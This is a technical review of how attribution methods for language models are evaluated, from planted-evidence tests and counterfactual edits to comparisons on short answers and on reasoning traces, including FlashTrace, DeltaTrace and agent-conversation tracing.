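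The measured recovery rate also depends on which tokens are eligible for ranking. On one variable-tracking task, information flow routes recovered 13.6% of the evidence in Pan and colleagues' test and 81.2% in Liang and colleagues', although both tests selected the top 10% of tokens. Liang and colleagues ranked only tokens in the passage body, which probably explains most of the difference.

In less artificial text, the model may need only some of the known evidence. *GECOBench* (2024), a test set of sentences with altered gendered words, therefore measures the share of the total attribution that falls on the altered words. If a sentence has two altered words with scores of 0.9 and 0, and two unaltered words with scores of 0 and 0.1, the result is 0.9, even though the method highlighted only one altered word. This way, a method doesn't lose points for leaving out a word that the model didn't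 use.

Planted prompts are usually easier and more uniform than a project's real data, so if a method fails on them, there is strong reason to doubt it. Passing shows only that the method can find the kind of evidence that was planted.

### Natural counterfactual edits

Another approach replaces the top-scored tokens with fluent text that supports a different answer. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested this on Gemma-2b, a small Google model, in one version fine-tuned for each classification task and one general instruction-following version. They trained three other language models as editors, which fill in masked words so that a text fits a given label. For each text, they followed these steps:

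1. Mask the 10% of tokens with the highest scores.
2. Have the editor fill the gaps to support the classifier's second-choice label.
3. If the classifier's answer doesn't change, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

A lower average percentage means a better ranking. To check whether the edited texts looked natural to the classifier, they flagged any text that it found less likely than 99% of the originals. With the instruction-following version and short film reviews, they flagged these shares for three of the attribution methods:

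| Change to the top-scored tokens | Texts flagged as unnatural |
|---|---|
| Editor's replacement | 1% to 11% |
| Deletion | 20% to 81% |
| Blocked attention | 63% to 81% |
| Mask or unknown-word token | 93% to nearly 100% |

For the fine-tuned version, the share was below 3% with every kind of change. The rankings of attribution methods agreed across the three editors on both versions, but with the other kinds of removal they agreed only on the fine-tuned version.

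On short film reviews, it took about 32% to 36% of the tokens to change the fine-tuned version's answer when they were ranked by gradient norm, compared with 44% to 46% when they were ranked at random. Integrated gradients did no better than random, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five steps along the path, far fewer than the 20 to 300 its inventors usually needed. For the instruction-following version, the differences were smaller, and on news topics no method consistently beat random.

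The study is small by current standards, with 200 texts per dataset and only classification tasks. Its test finds the smallest edit that changes an answer. This measures sensitivity, so the test may favour the gradient norm over methods that measure contribution. Editor models can also exploit a classifier's shortcuts, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge. A small project can use hand-written replacements for the top-ranked facts instead of training an editor.

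### Randomising the model's weights

Bau Lab's course notes describe a simple check that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. The researcher replaces the model's trained weights with random ones and recomputes the attribution scores. If the method explains what the model learned, the scores should now be very different. If they barely change, they reflect something else, such as the pattern of the input or the model's architecture.

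According to the notes, guided backpropagation, a gradient method for images, failed this check, while plain gradients passed. These results come from image models, so a language project should repeat the check and can compare the two sets of scores by rank correlation. Input×gradient multiplies by the embedding, so if the researcher randomises only the layers and keeps the embeddings, tokens with long embeddings may score highly in both models. Rollout is also likely to show a high correlation because it is biased toward early tokens.

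Passing this test means little on its own, because a method that outputs random numbers would also pass. Bau Lab recommends a related check, comparing the scores for different target outputs, which requires no new weights. Attention weights fail this check by design because they are the same for every target.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what a person can infer from scores alone. The theorem covers methods that satisfy both completeness, the property used earlier to check integrated gradients, and linearity, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models equal the sum of their scores. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

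The theorem concerns questions about how the model behaves near the input, such as whether a small increase in one feature would raise the output. It assumes that the model could be any member of a rich class of functions, a condition neural networks easily meet. In the worst case, any rule that answers such a question from the scores does no better than guessing. Its true-positive and true-negative rates sum to at most 1, which is the sum for a coin toss.

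A complete attribution method can give the same scores for two models that respond differently to small changes in the input. Suppose a model f has one input, with a reference value of 0 and an actual value of 1. A complete method must give the input a score of f(1) − f(0). If one model is a straight line from 0 to 1, and another starts at 0, rises to 1.2 at x = 0.9, falls to 1 at x = 1 and keeps falling, the score is 1 for both. Yet a small increase in the input from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The same can happen in a model with many inputs. Adding a function of one input that is zero at that input's reference and actual values, but steep near the actual value, changes the model's local behaviour without changing the integrated gradients or Shapley values.

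The theorem describes the worst case and doesn't establish how often trained language models behave this way. It doesn't cover plain gradients, which are not complete and directly give the slope at the input. The measured effect of removing part of the input also still stands. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on the relevant inputs. In practice, this means running the reworded prompt before claiming that rewording a word would change the answer, because a high integrated-gradients score for the word doesn't justify that claim.

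### Why agreement between methods is weak evidence

Attribution methods often agree because they share an assumption, so agreement does not always justify the added confidence that Bau Lab's notes suggest. For example, CP-LRP and DecompX freeze the same quantities, and saturation can distort both gradient and occlusion scores. Two methods can also correlate because both give recent tokens higher scores, whichever tokens the model relies on.

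Agreement between attribution methods is more informative when the methods would fail for different reasons. If a decomposition with frozen attention and occlusion with a plausible replacement both attribute the output to the same sentence, saturation or an odd filler token is less likely to explain the result. A direct test on new prompts is still stronger evidence than a similar heat map from a third method.

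### A minimum protocol

The following steps suit a project with a few hundred prompts and an open-weight model:

1. Split the prompts before computing any scores. Use one part to choose the method, layers, reference and other settings, and keep the rest for a single final test.
2. Compare the method with at least 20 random rankings per prompt, and with two position-only rankings, one that starts from the first token and one that starts from the last. A method that can't beat the better position-only ranking may have learned nothing about the text.
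3. Compute deletion and insertion curves with two kinds of removal, such as deleting whole sentences and replacing them with plausible text. At least one should differ from the way the method itself represents absence.
4. Report comprehensiveness and sufficiency at several values of k, along with the target scores on the full and empty inputs.
5. Write at least 50 prompts with planted evidence in random positions, and confirm that changing the evidence changes the answer.
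6. Randomise the weights and report the rank correlation between the old and new scores.
7. Give a confidence interval for the difference between the method and each comparison ranking, calculated prompt by prompt.

For the last step, suppose the method's deletion area is 0.04 lower than the random average over 100 prompts, and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.25. The standard error is 0.25 / √100 = 0.025, so the 95% interval for the improvement runs from about −0.01 to 0.09 and includes zero. Testing 400 similar prompts would halve the interval's width. Small test sets often need this caution, as in Liang and colleagues' HotpotQA test, where the gap between AttnLRP's 87.5% and DeltaTrace's 85.4% is one question out of 48.

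If the two kinds of removal give opposite results, researchers should report both and limit their claim to the kind of removal that matches their question. For example, researchers testing whether a chatbot needs a retrieved document should give most weight to deleting it, because that is the situation the chatbot would face.

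## What direct comparisons on short answers have found

Four studies have run several families of methods on the same models, mostly with answers of a word or two. A different method came first in each study. Only plain gradients and input×gradient appear in all four studies.

| Study | Models | Tasks | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jantsch and colleagues | Six, from GPT-2 Large to Qwen2.5 32B | Factual statements, questions about a passage, film reviews | Zeroing top-scored tokens lowers the answer's probability, and keeping only those tokens preserves it |
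| Huang and Chan | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B | Film reviews, yes/no questions, open-ended text | The same idea, mainly with random removals weighted by the scores |
| Ye and colleagues | Six, from Gemma 2 2B to 27B | Worked examples, one of them decisive | The decisive example ranks in the top two |
| Arras and colleagues | BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, two sizes each | Singular or plural verb | The verb's subject ranks highly |

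Jantsch and colleagues tested a new method of their own, as did Huang and Chan. Arras and colleagues extended both ALTI-Logit and relevance propagation, and two members of the team had helped develop AttnLRP. Ye and colleagues had no method of their own to promote.

### Answers that depend on one place in the text

Jantsch and colleagues used versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that replace removed tokens with zero embeddings. Disruption is the average share of the correct token's probability that remains as they remove more and more of the highest-scored tokens, so lower is better. Recovery is the share that remains when they keep only those tokens, so higher is better. The combined score is recovery minus disruption.

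They used three datasets. From SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, they kept questions with answers of at most two words. Known 1000 contains factual statements for the model to complete, and they kept the ones it completed correctly. For IMDb, the model labelled 1,000 short film reviews as positive or negative. These are the combined scores for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
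|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | **28.1** | **74.8** | **30.2** |
| Attention, mean of all layers | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Input×gradient | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Information flow routes | −4.3 | 12.4 | −0.5 |
| Plain gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
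| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

A random ranking should score about zero, because removing a random part of a text leaves a random part behind. It does so on SQuAD and IMDb, but it scores 8.6 on the factual statements in Known 1000, perhaps because of rounding in very short prompts. Input×gradient did no better than that chance level on Known 1000.

On SQuAD, mean attention comes within 2.4 points of the new method without a backward pass. The answers are phrases copied from the passage, which is the case that suits attention best. Mean attention also came second on the other three models that Jantsch and colleagues tested on SQuAD, while other methods moved around a great deal:

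| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 4B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 74.8 | 32.4 | 81.9 | 62.9 |
| Mean attention | 72.4 | 27.9 | 79.9 | 55.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 61.6 | 16.2 | 8.6 | 47.3 |
| DePass | 59.2 | 14.9 | 52.5 | 46.0 |
| Plain gradient | −3.3 | −1.4 | −22.3 | −3.6 |

Integrated gradients ranks third on Llama 3.1 8B but scores only 8.6 on Qwen3 4B. Jantsch and colleagues give no step count or reference for it, so the drop could come from the model or from a poor approximation of the integral. A completeness check on each model would have helped distinguish these causes.

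Jantsch and colleagues write that the other models reproduce the same ordering. This is mostly true of first place, which their method took in 10 of 12 model and dataset combinations. DePass beat it on Known 1000 with Qwen3 4B (20.5 against 15.8), and mean attention beat it on IMDb with Llama 2 7B (31.9 against 26.3). Rollout and information flow routes scored below random on Known 1000 with all six models. The bias toward early tokens described earlier may partly explain this.

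### Judgements about a whole text

Most methods lost their advantage on the film reviews. Jantsch and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a SQuAD answer depends on one short span, while the evidence for a review's sentiment is spread over many words. They argue that their method accumulates this scattered evidence because it follows both content and control.

One of their experiments supports part of this account. Their method scored 38.3 on IMDb with equal weights on content and control, 27.4 with all the weight on content, and 6.5 with all the weight on control. Putting all the weight on content amounts to freezing the attention weights and the feed-forward gates. However, DePass also freezes attention and scored −15.8, so freezing attention can't be the main reason for DePass's failure. Another possible cause is the rule it uses to divide feed-forward outputs.

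The 38.3 comes from the same model, dataset and weights as the 30.2 in the main results. The two runs may have used different reviews, but with a difference this large, gaps of a few points between methods clearly mean little here. There is also less to measure on IMDb, because the model kept about 85% of its original probability on average when tokens were removed at random.

Huang and Chan tested film reviews too, along with BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a paragraph. In one test they removed tokens in order of their scores, 5% at a time, and recorded how often the model's answer flipped. The table gives the average flip rate over all steps, and higher is better.

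| Method | IMDb, Llama 3.1 8B | IMDb, Mistral 7B | BoolQ, Llama 3.1 8B | BoolQ, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 25.7% | **27.2%** | 23.9% | 27.8% |
| Value zeroing | **26.2%** | 24.2% | 24.9% | 25.8% |
| Input×gradient | 19.3% | 19.5% | **29.6%** | 30.2% |
| Gradient norm | 16.8% | 19.0% | **29.6%** | **30.6%** |
| Integrated gradients | 16.9% | 17.3% | 28.5% | 28.1% |
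| Random | 17.7% | 18.9% | 22.9% | 23.4% |

On both models, the ranking of methods reverses between reviews and BoolQ. Attention and value zeroing work best on reviews, where integrated gradients does worse than random. The gradient methods work best on BoolQ, where attention is barely better than random with Llama.

On SQuAD, by contrast, attention did well and plain gradients failed. The type of answer may explain the difference. Both datasets ask questions about a passage, but the model can copy a SQuAD answer from the passage, while it has to work out whether a BoolQ answer is "true" or "false". The choice of layer doesn't explain the difference, because last-layer attention also scored 60.1 on SQuAD.

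Huang and Chan's main results average their corrected soft measures over five datasets. On sufficiency, every method except ReAGent, which they ran with reduced settings to save time, averages between 0.487 and 0.505 on one of the two smaller models and between 0.454 and 0.467 on the other. Random scores average 0.427 and 0.365, so the methods beat chance, but the differences between them are too small to guide a choice.

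Even that advantage over random scores appears mainly when the test keeps more than half of the input. On SST2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, most methods beat random scores with Llama when the test kept 50% to 65% of the words. Huang and Chan suggest that the model may need a good deal of surrounding text to do the task at all, or that the methods may rank the most important words in the wrong order, but they can't tell which. Either way, these results give little support to the common practice of highlighting the top 10% of words and treating them as sufficient for the answer.

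Huang and Chan's method, Grad-ELLM, has the highest average comprehensiveness on all three models, but its lead is fragile. On one of the smaller models, BoolQ largely determines the average because its scores range from about 1.6 to 2.4, while none on the other four datasets exceeds 0.82. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM falls from first to fourth, averaging 0.55, compared with 0.57 for value zeroing and attention. On the other smaller model, Grad-ELLM leads the next method by 0.520 to 0.517.

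### Prompts with a known decisive part

Ye and colleagues avoided removal tests by building prompts in which one worked example settles which of two rules is correct. They wrote 360 questions for each task, fine-tuned the models until they could solve them, and discarded wrong answers. Most prompts had ten examples, for which a random ranking would put the decisive one in the top two 20% of the time.

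Erasure did best overall. Because the tasks are unsolvable in principle without the decisive example, Ye and colleagues treat this partly as a check on their design, and they acknowledge that the design favours erasure. They were more surprised that it often failed. They therefore removed the decisive example and measured how often Gemma 2 2B still gave the right answer:

| The two possible rules | Still right, first rule correct | Still right, second rule correct | Erasure, top two | Erasure, first place |
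|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed position, or odd one out | 98.0% | 0.5% | 58.2% | 56.0% |
| Add letters, or multiply them | 34.5% | 65.5% | 93.1% | 92.2% |
| Type of verb, or type of object | 100% | 0% | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| Verb in "-ing" form, or first word "The" | 98.0% | 2.0% | 52.5% | 50.0% |
| Contains an adjective, or in title case | 68.5% | 31.5% | 59.0% | 51.1% |

In the verb-or-object task, the model always follows the verb rule when the examples fit both rules. When the verb rule is the correct one, removing the decisive example has no effect for erasure to detect. Each rule is correct in half of the prompts, which matches erasure's 50.3%. The last task fits this explanation less well, because the model's preference is weaker there but erasure does no better.

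These cases may not count as errors. If the model would have given the same answer without the example, a low score correctly reflects the effect of removing it. The test is based on the assumption that the model used the example, so it marks the low score wrong. Ye and colleagues accept that a model's built-in preference for one rule can't be attributed to any input token.

Across all six tasks, the gradient norm was usually the most accurate of the gradient methods and integrated gradients the least. Attention weights generally failed. A much simpler baseline, choosing the example spelled most like the question, did fairly well, although the gradient norm often beat it. Nearly every method failed on three of the tasks (verb or object, "-ing" or "The", adjective or title case). Ye and colleagues found similar patterns in the models before fine-tuning.

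The gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models, but larger models did better when asked to pick the most helpful example themselves, especially on the position task and a simple lookup task. When the number of examples rose from 10 to 50 or 100, the gradient methods held steady or improved on Gemma 2 2B, while the model's own choices got worse.

Accuracy also varied with the decisive example's position in the prompt. In the verb-or-object task, erasure and the gradient norm were more accurate when that example came early. A project using this kind of test should therefore report accuracy at each position as well as the average.

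Arras and colleagues instead used natural sentences and treated the verb's subject as the expected evidence. The table below gives the average of 1 divided by the subject's rank. A score of 1 means that the method always ranked the subject first, and a method that always ranked it second would score 0.5.

| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
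| ALTI-Logit | not run | **0.81** | **0.85** | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| CP-LRP | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | **0.81** | **0.76** |
| Gradient norm | **0.72** | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Input×gradient | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Random | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

ALTI-Logit is clearly best on GPT-2, and AttnLRP is clearly best on Llama. This difference is unexplained, but the start token may contribute to it. In the sample heat maps for Llama 3.2 1B, ALTI-Logit gave high scores to both the subject and the start token. If the start token ranks first, the subject can score at most 0.5 for that sentence. Repeating the test without the start token would show how much of the gap this accounts for.

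The gradient norm ranks first on BERT base but falls to about chance on Llama. The ranking also depends on the measure. When Arras and colleagues counted how often a score had the expected sign (positive for the subject, zero or negative for every other token), input×gradient came first on every model. But its accuracy was between 50% and 61%, compared with 50% for random scores, and they concluded that this measure rests on a bad assumption.

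### Why the rankings change

A method can do well on a question with one decisive span by ranking a few tokens correctly. If three tokens in a 100-token passage contain the answer, the order of the other 97 barely matters. In a review, dozens of words may each have a small effect, and some oppose the label. One positive review in Jantsch and colleagues' examples calls the film "superb" but says a scene was "cut way too short". Attention weights have no sign, so they can't separate words that support the label from words that oppose it. Signed scores aren't enough, though, since input×gradient and DePass both produce them and did poorly on IMDb.

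Results also depend on how the test removes tokens. In Huang and Chan's tests, value zeroing came first or second on average when they removed tokens outright in order of score. In the soft comprehensiveness test, which also depends on the sizes of the scores, it fell slightly below random on one of the two smaller models. Grad-ELLM, by contrast, did well on soft comprehensiveness but less well when the test restored tokens in order. Huang and Chan attribute this to its dense heat maps, in which many words have similar scores and a little noise can change their order.

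None of the four studies varied the target score alone, so its influence is harder to measure. Ye and colleagues used a contrastive target for erasure, the gradient norm and input×gradient, but applied integrated gradients to the probability of a single answer. The choice of target may therefore explain some of the poor results for integrated gradients.

Using probability can also affect integrated gradients more than input×gradient. With two plausible answers, using probability only rescales the input×gradient scores. Integrated gradients adds up gradients from many points along a path, and probability gives the most weight to points where the model is undecided, which may be far from the real prompt. Ye and colleagues suspect that the partly faded prompts along the path no longer define the same task. If so, the gradients there are weak evidence of how the model solved the original task.

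Implementation defaults can matter as much as the choice of family. On IMDb with Llama 2 7B, attention scored 31.9, the best result on that dataset, when Jantsch and colleagues averaged the layers, but only 1.1, close to random, when they used the last layer alone. For integrated gradients, Huang and Chan used 16 steps, fewer than its inventors usually needed, while Ye and colleagues kept a software library's default settings. When they changed the reference from zero vectors to padding tokens on Gemma 2 2B, accuracy fell on every task.

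### Which findings recur

The dependence on task and model appears in all four studies, so a ranking from one of them is weak evidence about a different task. A few narrower results also recur:

- **Attention beats input×gradient on film reviews when the test removes tokens in order of score.** This holds for both models that Jantsch and colleagues tested on IMDb and both that Huang and Chan tested. It doesn't always hold for soft comprehensiveness.
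- **Input×gradient is often close to random.** It was near or below chance on Known 1000 with most of Jantsch and colleagues' models, and on the verb task with GPT-2 small. BoolQ is the clear exception.

Studies disagree on whether the gradient norm or integrated gradients works better. The gradient norm did better on all of Ye and colleagues' tasks, but integrated gradients beat plain gradients on SQuAD with all four of Jantsch and colleagues' models. The two nearly tied in Huang and Chan's sufficiency results. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, preferred integrated gradients to attention rollout and SHAP (a Shapley-based method) for film reviews, but judged the highlighted words by eye, which measures plausibility.

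Other results each come from a single study. Only Ye and colleagues found that gradient methods get worse as models grow. On Huang and Chan's sufficiency measure, input×gradient beat random by about as much on Llama 3.1 70B (0.08) as on the two smaller models (0.08 and 0.10). In the verb test, the gradient norm got worse from BERT base to BERT large but hardly changed between the two GPT-2 models. Erasure's first place also comes from one study, whose design favoured it, and the switch between ALTI-Logit and AttnLRP comes from one grammatical task.

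The methods that did best in different studies have mostly not been compared with each other. Arras and colleagues left out occlusion, attention and integrated gradients, and none of the other three studies included AttnLRP or ALTI-Logit. The four studies therefore don't show whether AttnLRP would beat mean attention on SQuAD, or whether Layer-wise Target Propagation would beat either method at finding the subject of a verb.

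## Long prompts, long answers and reasoning traces

Many current models write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, often from a prompt that contains several documents. Explaining such an answer means combining scores over many output tokens and deciding how to treat the text the model wrote itself.

### Why the original evidence scores low

As a language model generates text, its earlier output becomes part of its input. Suppose a document gives a door code as 4817. The model writes "The document gives the code as 4817" in its reasoning, and then answers "4817". It can copy the number from its reasoning, so an attribution of the answer may score the reasoning high and the document low. Those scores can be correct for that step and still fail to show that the number came from the document.

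Pan and colleagues measured the effect on one variable-tracking prompt that Qwen3 8B answered correctly both with and without reasoning. With reasoning, the prompt's share of the total attribution fell from 19% to 7%. The share of evidence tokens in the top 10% fell from 26% to 9%. This ranking covered only prompt tokens, so dropping the scores on generated text and rescaling the rest would not have repaired it. The results come from a single prompt, so the effect may usually be larger or smaller.

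Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a more general repair called CAGE. It applies an ordinary attribution method to every generated token or sentence, sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. If A is the table of these shares, the total influence along all paths is

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The first term covers direct influence, the second covers influence through one intermediate token, and so on. Across several models and datasets, this improved the underlying methods' faithfulness by up to 40% on average.

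CAGE can't show evidence against an answer, because it discards negative scores. It also multiplies shares, which loses information in the same way as attention rollout does. If a reasoning sentence combines two facts and the answer uses only one, both facts receive credit.

### Explaining the answer or the whole response

For a saved response y and a prompt x, the target score is

F(x; y) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

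where t runs over the positions the researcher wants to explain. These can be the answer tokens alone or the whole response, including the reasoning. The response stays fixed when the prompt changes. In the door-code example, the log-probabilities might be:

| Part of the response | With the document | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4817" in the reasoning | −0.10 | −9.10 | 9.00 |
| Rest of the reasoning | −12.00 | −13.00 | 1.00 |
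| "4817" in the answer | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Whole response | −12.11 | −22.12 | 10.01 |

If the target is the answer alone, the document looks irrelevant, because the saved reasoning still contains the code. If the target is the whole response, the document scores highly for supplying the code, but an instruction about tone or layout can also score highly because it affects many tokens. A compromise is to explain only the position where the key fact first appears in the reasoning.

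Neither target shows whether the model would have reached the same answer without the document. To find out, a researcher has to remove the document, let the model write new reasoning, and compare the final answers over repeated runs.

Researchers can also study the reasoning itself, but single tokens are usually too small a unit for this. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* pools integrated gradients over segments to find those that contribute to the answer. *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (Xu, Pan and colleagues) combines attention and gradients into scores, then pools the scores into maps from one reasoning step to another. In several models, the shallow layers focused too much on the current step and barely used earlier context.

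### FlashTrace

Pan and colleagues' own method, FlashTrace, extends information flow routes to long outputs. It makes two changes.

The first is to explain a group of tokens at once. In one attention head, position j adds aᵢⱼvⱼ to position i, where vⱼ is the value vector after the output matrix. Its contribution to a whole group S is

Σᵢ aᵢⱼ vⱼ = vⱼ × Σᵢ aᵢⱼ

with i running over S. FlashTrace therefore adds up the attention weights first and handles each source vector once, however long the answer is. It then measures how close this contribution is to the sum of the group's vectors, using the proximity formula from information flow routes. The answer tokens' own vectors can partly cancel in that sum. If two of them are (3, 1) and (−3, 1), the sum is (0, 2), so a source that adds (1, 0) to the first and nothing to the second scores zero. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but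 did not see it harm their results.

The second change is to trace credit back through the reasoning:

1. Score the prompt and the reasoning for their contribution to the answer.
2. Use the reasoning tokens' scores as weights, and make the weighted reasoning the new target.
3. Score the prompt for its contribution to that target.
4. Multiply these scores by the share of credit that the reasoning received in step 1, and add them to the prompt's direct scores.

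Suppose 2% of the answer's credit goes to sentence A, 8% to sentence B and 90% to the reasoning. Of the reasoning's credit, 50% goes to A, 10% to B and 40% to other reasoning tokens. A's final score is 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.47, and B's is 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17, so A now ranks above B. The remaining 0.36 stays with the reasoning tokens unless the researcher repeats steps 2 to 4.

This tracing did not improve faithfulness much in Pan and colleagues' own test, although they say it does so significantly. On MoreHopQA, a set of multi-step questions, RISE (the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better) was 0.127 without tracing, 0.128 with one round and 0.133 with three. Plain information flow routes scored 0.146, so FlashTrace's advantage on this dataset seems to come from grouping the answer tokens.

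Grouping also had a large effect on HotpotQA. When FlashTrace explained only the last output token, its RISE score rose from 0.033 to 0.214, and it recovered 16% of the evidence instead of 38%.

FlashTrace's scores have no sign, so they don't show whether a token supports or opposes the output. Pan and colleagues report that when many tokens each supply a little evidence, the scores spread thinly and important tokens can drop out of the top ranks. They also report that formatting and connecting words can receive more credit than their meaning warrants.

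### DeltaTrace

DeltaTrace, by Liang and colleagues, starts from a measured change in the response's log-probability and divides it among the prompt tokens:

1. Run the model on the original prompt followed by the saved response.
2. Replace all the prompt tokens under study with the end-of-sequence token, and run the model again with the same response.
3. Subtract the second log-probability from the first to get the change, ΔF.
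4. Work backward through the network, using a secant slope at each operation. For a function of one number, this is the change in output between the two runs divided by the change in input.
5. At the embeddings, multiply each token's accumulated slope by the change in its embedding, and add up the entries.

The secant slope avoids the saturation problem of ordinary gradients. In the three-token example from the first section, suppose the reference sets the values to zero and keeps the attention weights unchanged. From the reference run to the actual run, the weighted sum rises from 0 to 0.8 and the capped output from 0 to 0.5. The gradient at the actual input is zero, but the secant slope is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. This gives A, B and C scores of 0, 0.375 and 0.125, the same as integrated gradients.

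In a real model, the attention weights change too. For a weight a and a value v, DeltaTrace uses

Δ(av) = (mean of a) × Δv + (mean of v) × Δa

where each mean is over the two runs. If the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the value from 1 to 2, their product rises from 0.2 to 1.2. The value receives 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 of this change and the weight receives 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. A token can therefore earn credit for changing where a head attends, which FlashTrace doesn't allow.

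The final scores are signed and sum to ΔF, so a researcher can add them over sentences or documents. However, ΔF is the effect of replacing all the tokens together, and one token's score is not the effect of removing that token alone. Treating weight and value equally is a convention. With a reference of zero, DeltaTrace divides the product 2 × 3 × 4 exactly as AttnLRP does, so its scores can also depend on the order in which a program multiplies the factors.

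### DeltaTrace against six other methods

Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on Qwen3 8B, using 13 tasks and 1,243 examples that Pan and colleagues had released. Besides methods already described, they included context length probing, which scores a token by how the model's prediction changes when the available context grows to include it. These are the RISE results on four of the tasks:

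| Method | HotpotQA | MoreHopQA | MATH | Retrieving 8 keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.133 | 0.249 | 0.380 | 0.499 |
| ReAGent | 0.145 | 0.265 | 0.388 | 0.487 |
| Context length probing | 0.101 | 0.249 | 0.362 | 0.510 |
| AttnLRP | 0.155 | 0.286 | 0.368 | 0.377 |
| Information flow routes | 0.075 | 0.146 | 0.354 | 0.371 |
| FlashTrace | 0.033 | 0.128 | 0.349 | **0.352** |
| DeltaTrace | **0.028** | **0.070** | **0.232** | 0.429 |

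DeltaTrace had the lowest (best) RISE on 10 of the 13 tasks. FlashTrace did better on the other three, which require finding the values of two, four or eight different keys. The gap was negligible for two keys (0.072 against 0.068) but clear for eight. DeltaTrace still recovered more of the planted evidence than any other method on these three tasks, including 47% against FlashTrace's 40% with four keys.

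Liang and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5 9B, which mixes softmax attention with linear attention. DeltaTrace beat FlashTrace on RISE in 9 of 13 tasks, and found every supporting fact for 96% of the HotpotQA questions, compared with 58% for FlashTrace.

The comparison favours DeltaTrace because its reference matches the removal used in the deletion test and because it explains the whole response, which is what the test scores. Pan and colleagues had the five older methods explain only the final answer, then discarded the scores on the reasoning. Liang and colleagues' figures for these methods match theirs to within rounding, so the two papers don't provide independent measurements.

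This difference in targets probably explains much of occlusion's poor results. When the saved reasoning is kept in place, removing a sentence from the prompt may barely affect the answer, even if it strongly affects the reasoning. Occlusion can use the log-probability of the whole response instead without modification, and a comparison of methods should use the same target for all of them.

### The conflicting results on information flow routes

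Among the five older methods, information flow routes had the lowest RISE on all 13 tasks. Yet Jantsch and colleagues found them close to random on short answers. On SQuAD with Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing the tokens that the routes ranked highest left 50.2% of the answer's probability on average, compared with 50.6% for random tokens. The two sets of tests differ in almost every respect:

| | Short answers (Jantsch and colleagues) | Reasoning (Pan and colleagues; Liang and colleagues) |
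|---|---|---|
| Task | Complete a fact, answer from a passage, label a review | Retrieve planted facts, combine facts, solve maths problems |
| Output that the routes explain | One token | All answer tokens, averaged |
| Output that the test scores | The same token | The reasoning and the answer |
| Removal | Zero embeddings | End-of-sequence tokens |
| Unit | Tokens | Tokens for the routes and AttnLRP, sentences for occlusion, ReAGent and context length probing |
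| Other methods | Attention, gradients, DePass, Layer-wise Target Propagation | Occlusion, ReAGent, context length probing, AttnLRP, FlashTrace, DeltaTrace |

No other method appears in both columns, so the routes may have looked better on reasoning partly because they were compared with weaker methods there. That can't explain why they scored near chance on SQuAD.

The routes also found every supporting fact for 85% of the HotpotQA questions, level with DeltaTrace, so their success on reasoning isn't just a product of the deletion test. It also doesn't depend on keeping only correct answers, since Pan and colleagues measured a RISE of 0.040 for the routes and 0.232 for AttnLRP without that filter, at a prompt length of 4,096 tokens. The need to copy text from the prompt doesn't distinguish the two sets of tests either, because SQuAD answers are also copied phrases.

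Some indirect evidence suggests that the number of tokens being explained matters. FlashTrace, a method closely related to the routes, did much worse when it explained only the last token. But the last token of a response may be a punctuation mark or an end marker, which is a poorer target than the first word of a SQuAD answer. Nobody has run this test on the routes.

A difference in implementation is a plausible cause, but this is conjecture. Turning the routes into token scores usually means multiplying importances along paths through the layers, which favours early tokens. FlashTrace instead adds up each position's scores across the layers without following paths between them. Pan and colleagues describe their version of the routes as FlashTrace applied to one token at a time, so it may lack the bias toward early tokens. If Jantsch and colleagues multiplied along paths, the two groups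 tested different methods under the same name.

The effects of the unit and the kind of removal on short answers are also untested. Running both implementations on the same SQuAD prompts, with both kinds of removal, would settle most of these questions. Until then, a project that uses information flow routes should report how it computed the token scores and compare those scores with a ranking by position alone.

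### Agent conversations

Conversations with AI agents add more intermediate text, such as earlier replies, calls to software tools and the results of those calls. Tokengeist, by Tang and colleagues, traces a statement back through these turns:

1. Apply any attribution method to the statement, and score each earlier turn by its highest-scoring sentence.
2. Keep the top three turns.
3. Stop at a turn written by the user or supplied as system instructions.
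4. At a tool result, go to the assistant turn that called the tool.
5. At an assistant turn, explain that whole turn in the same way.

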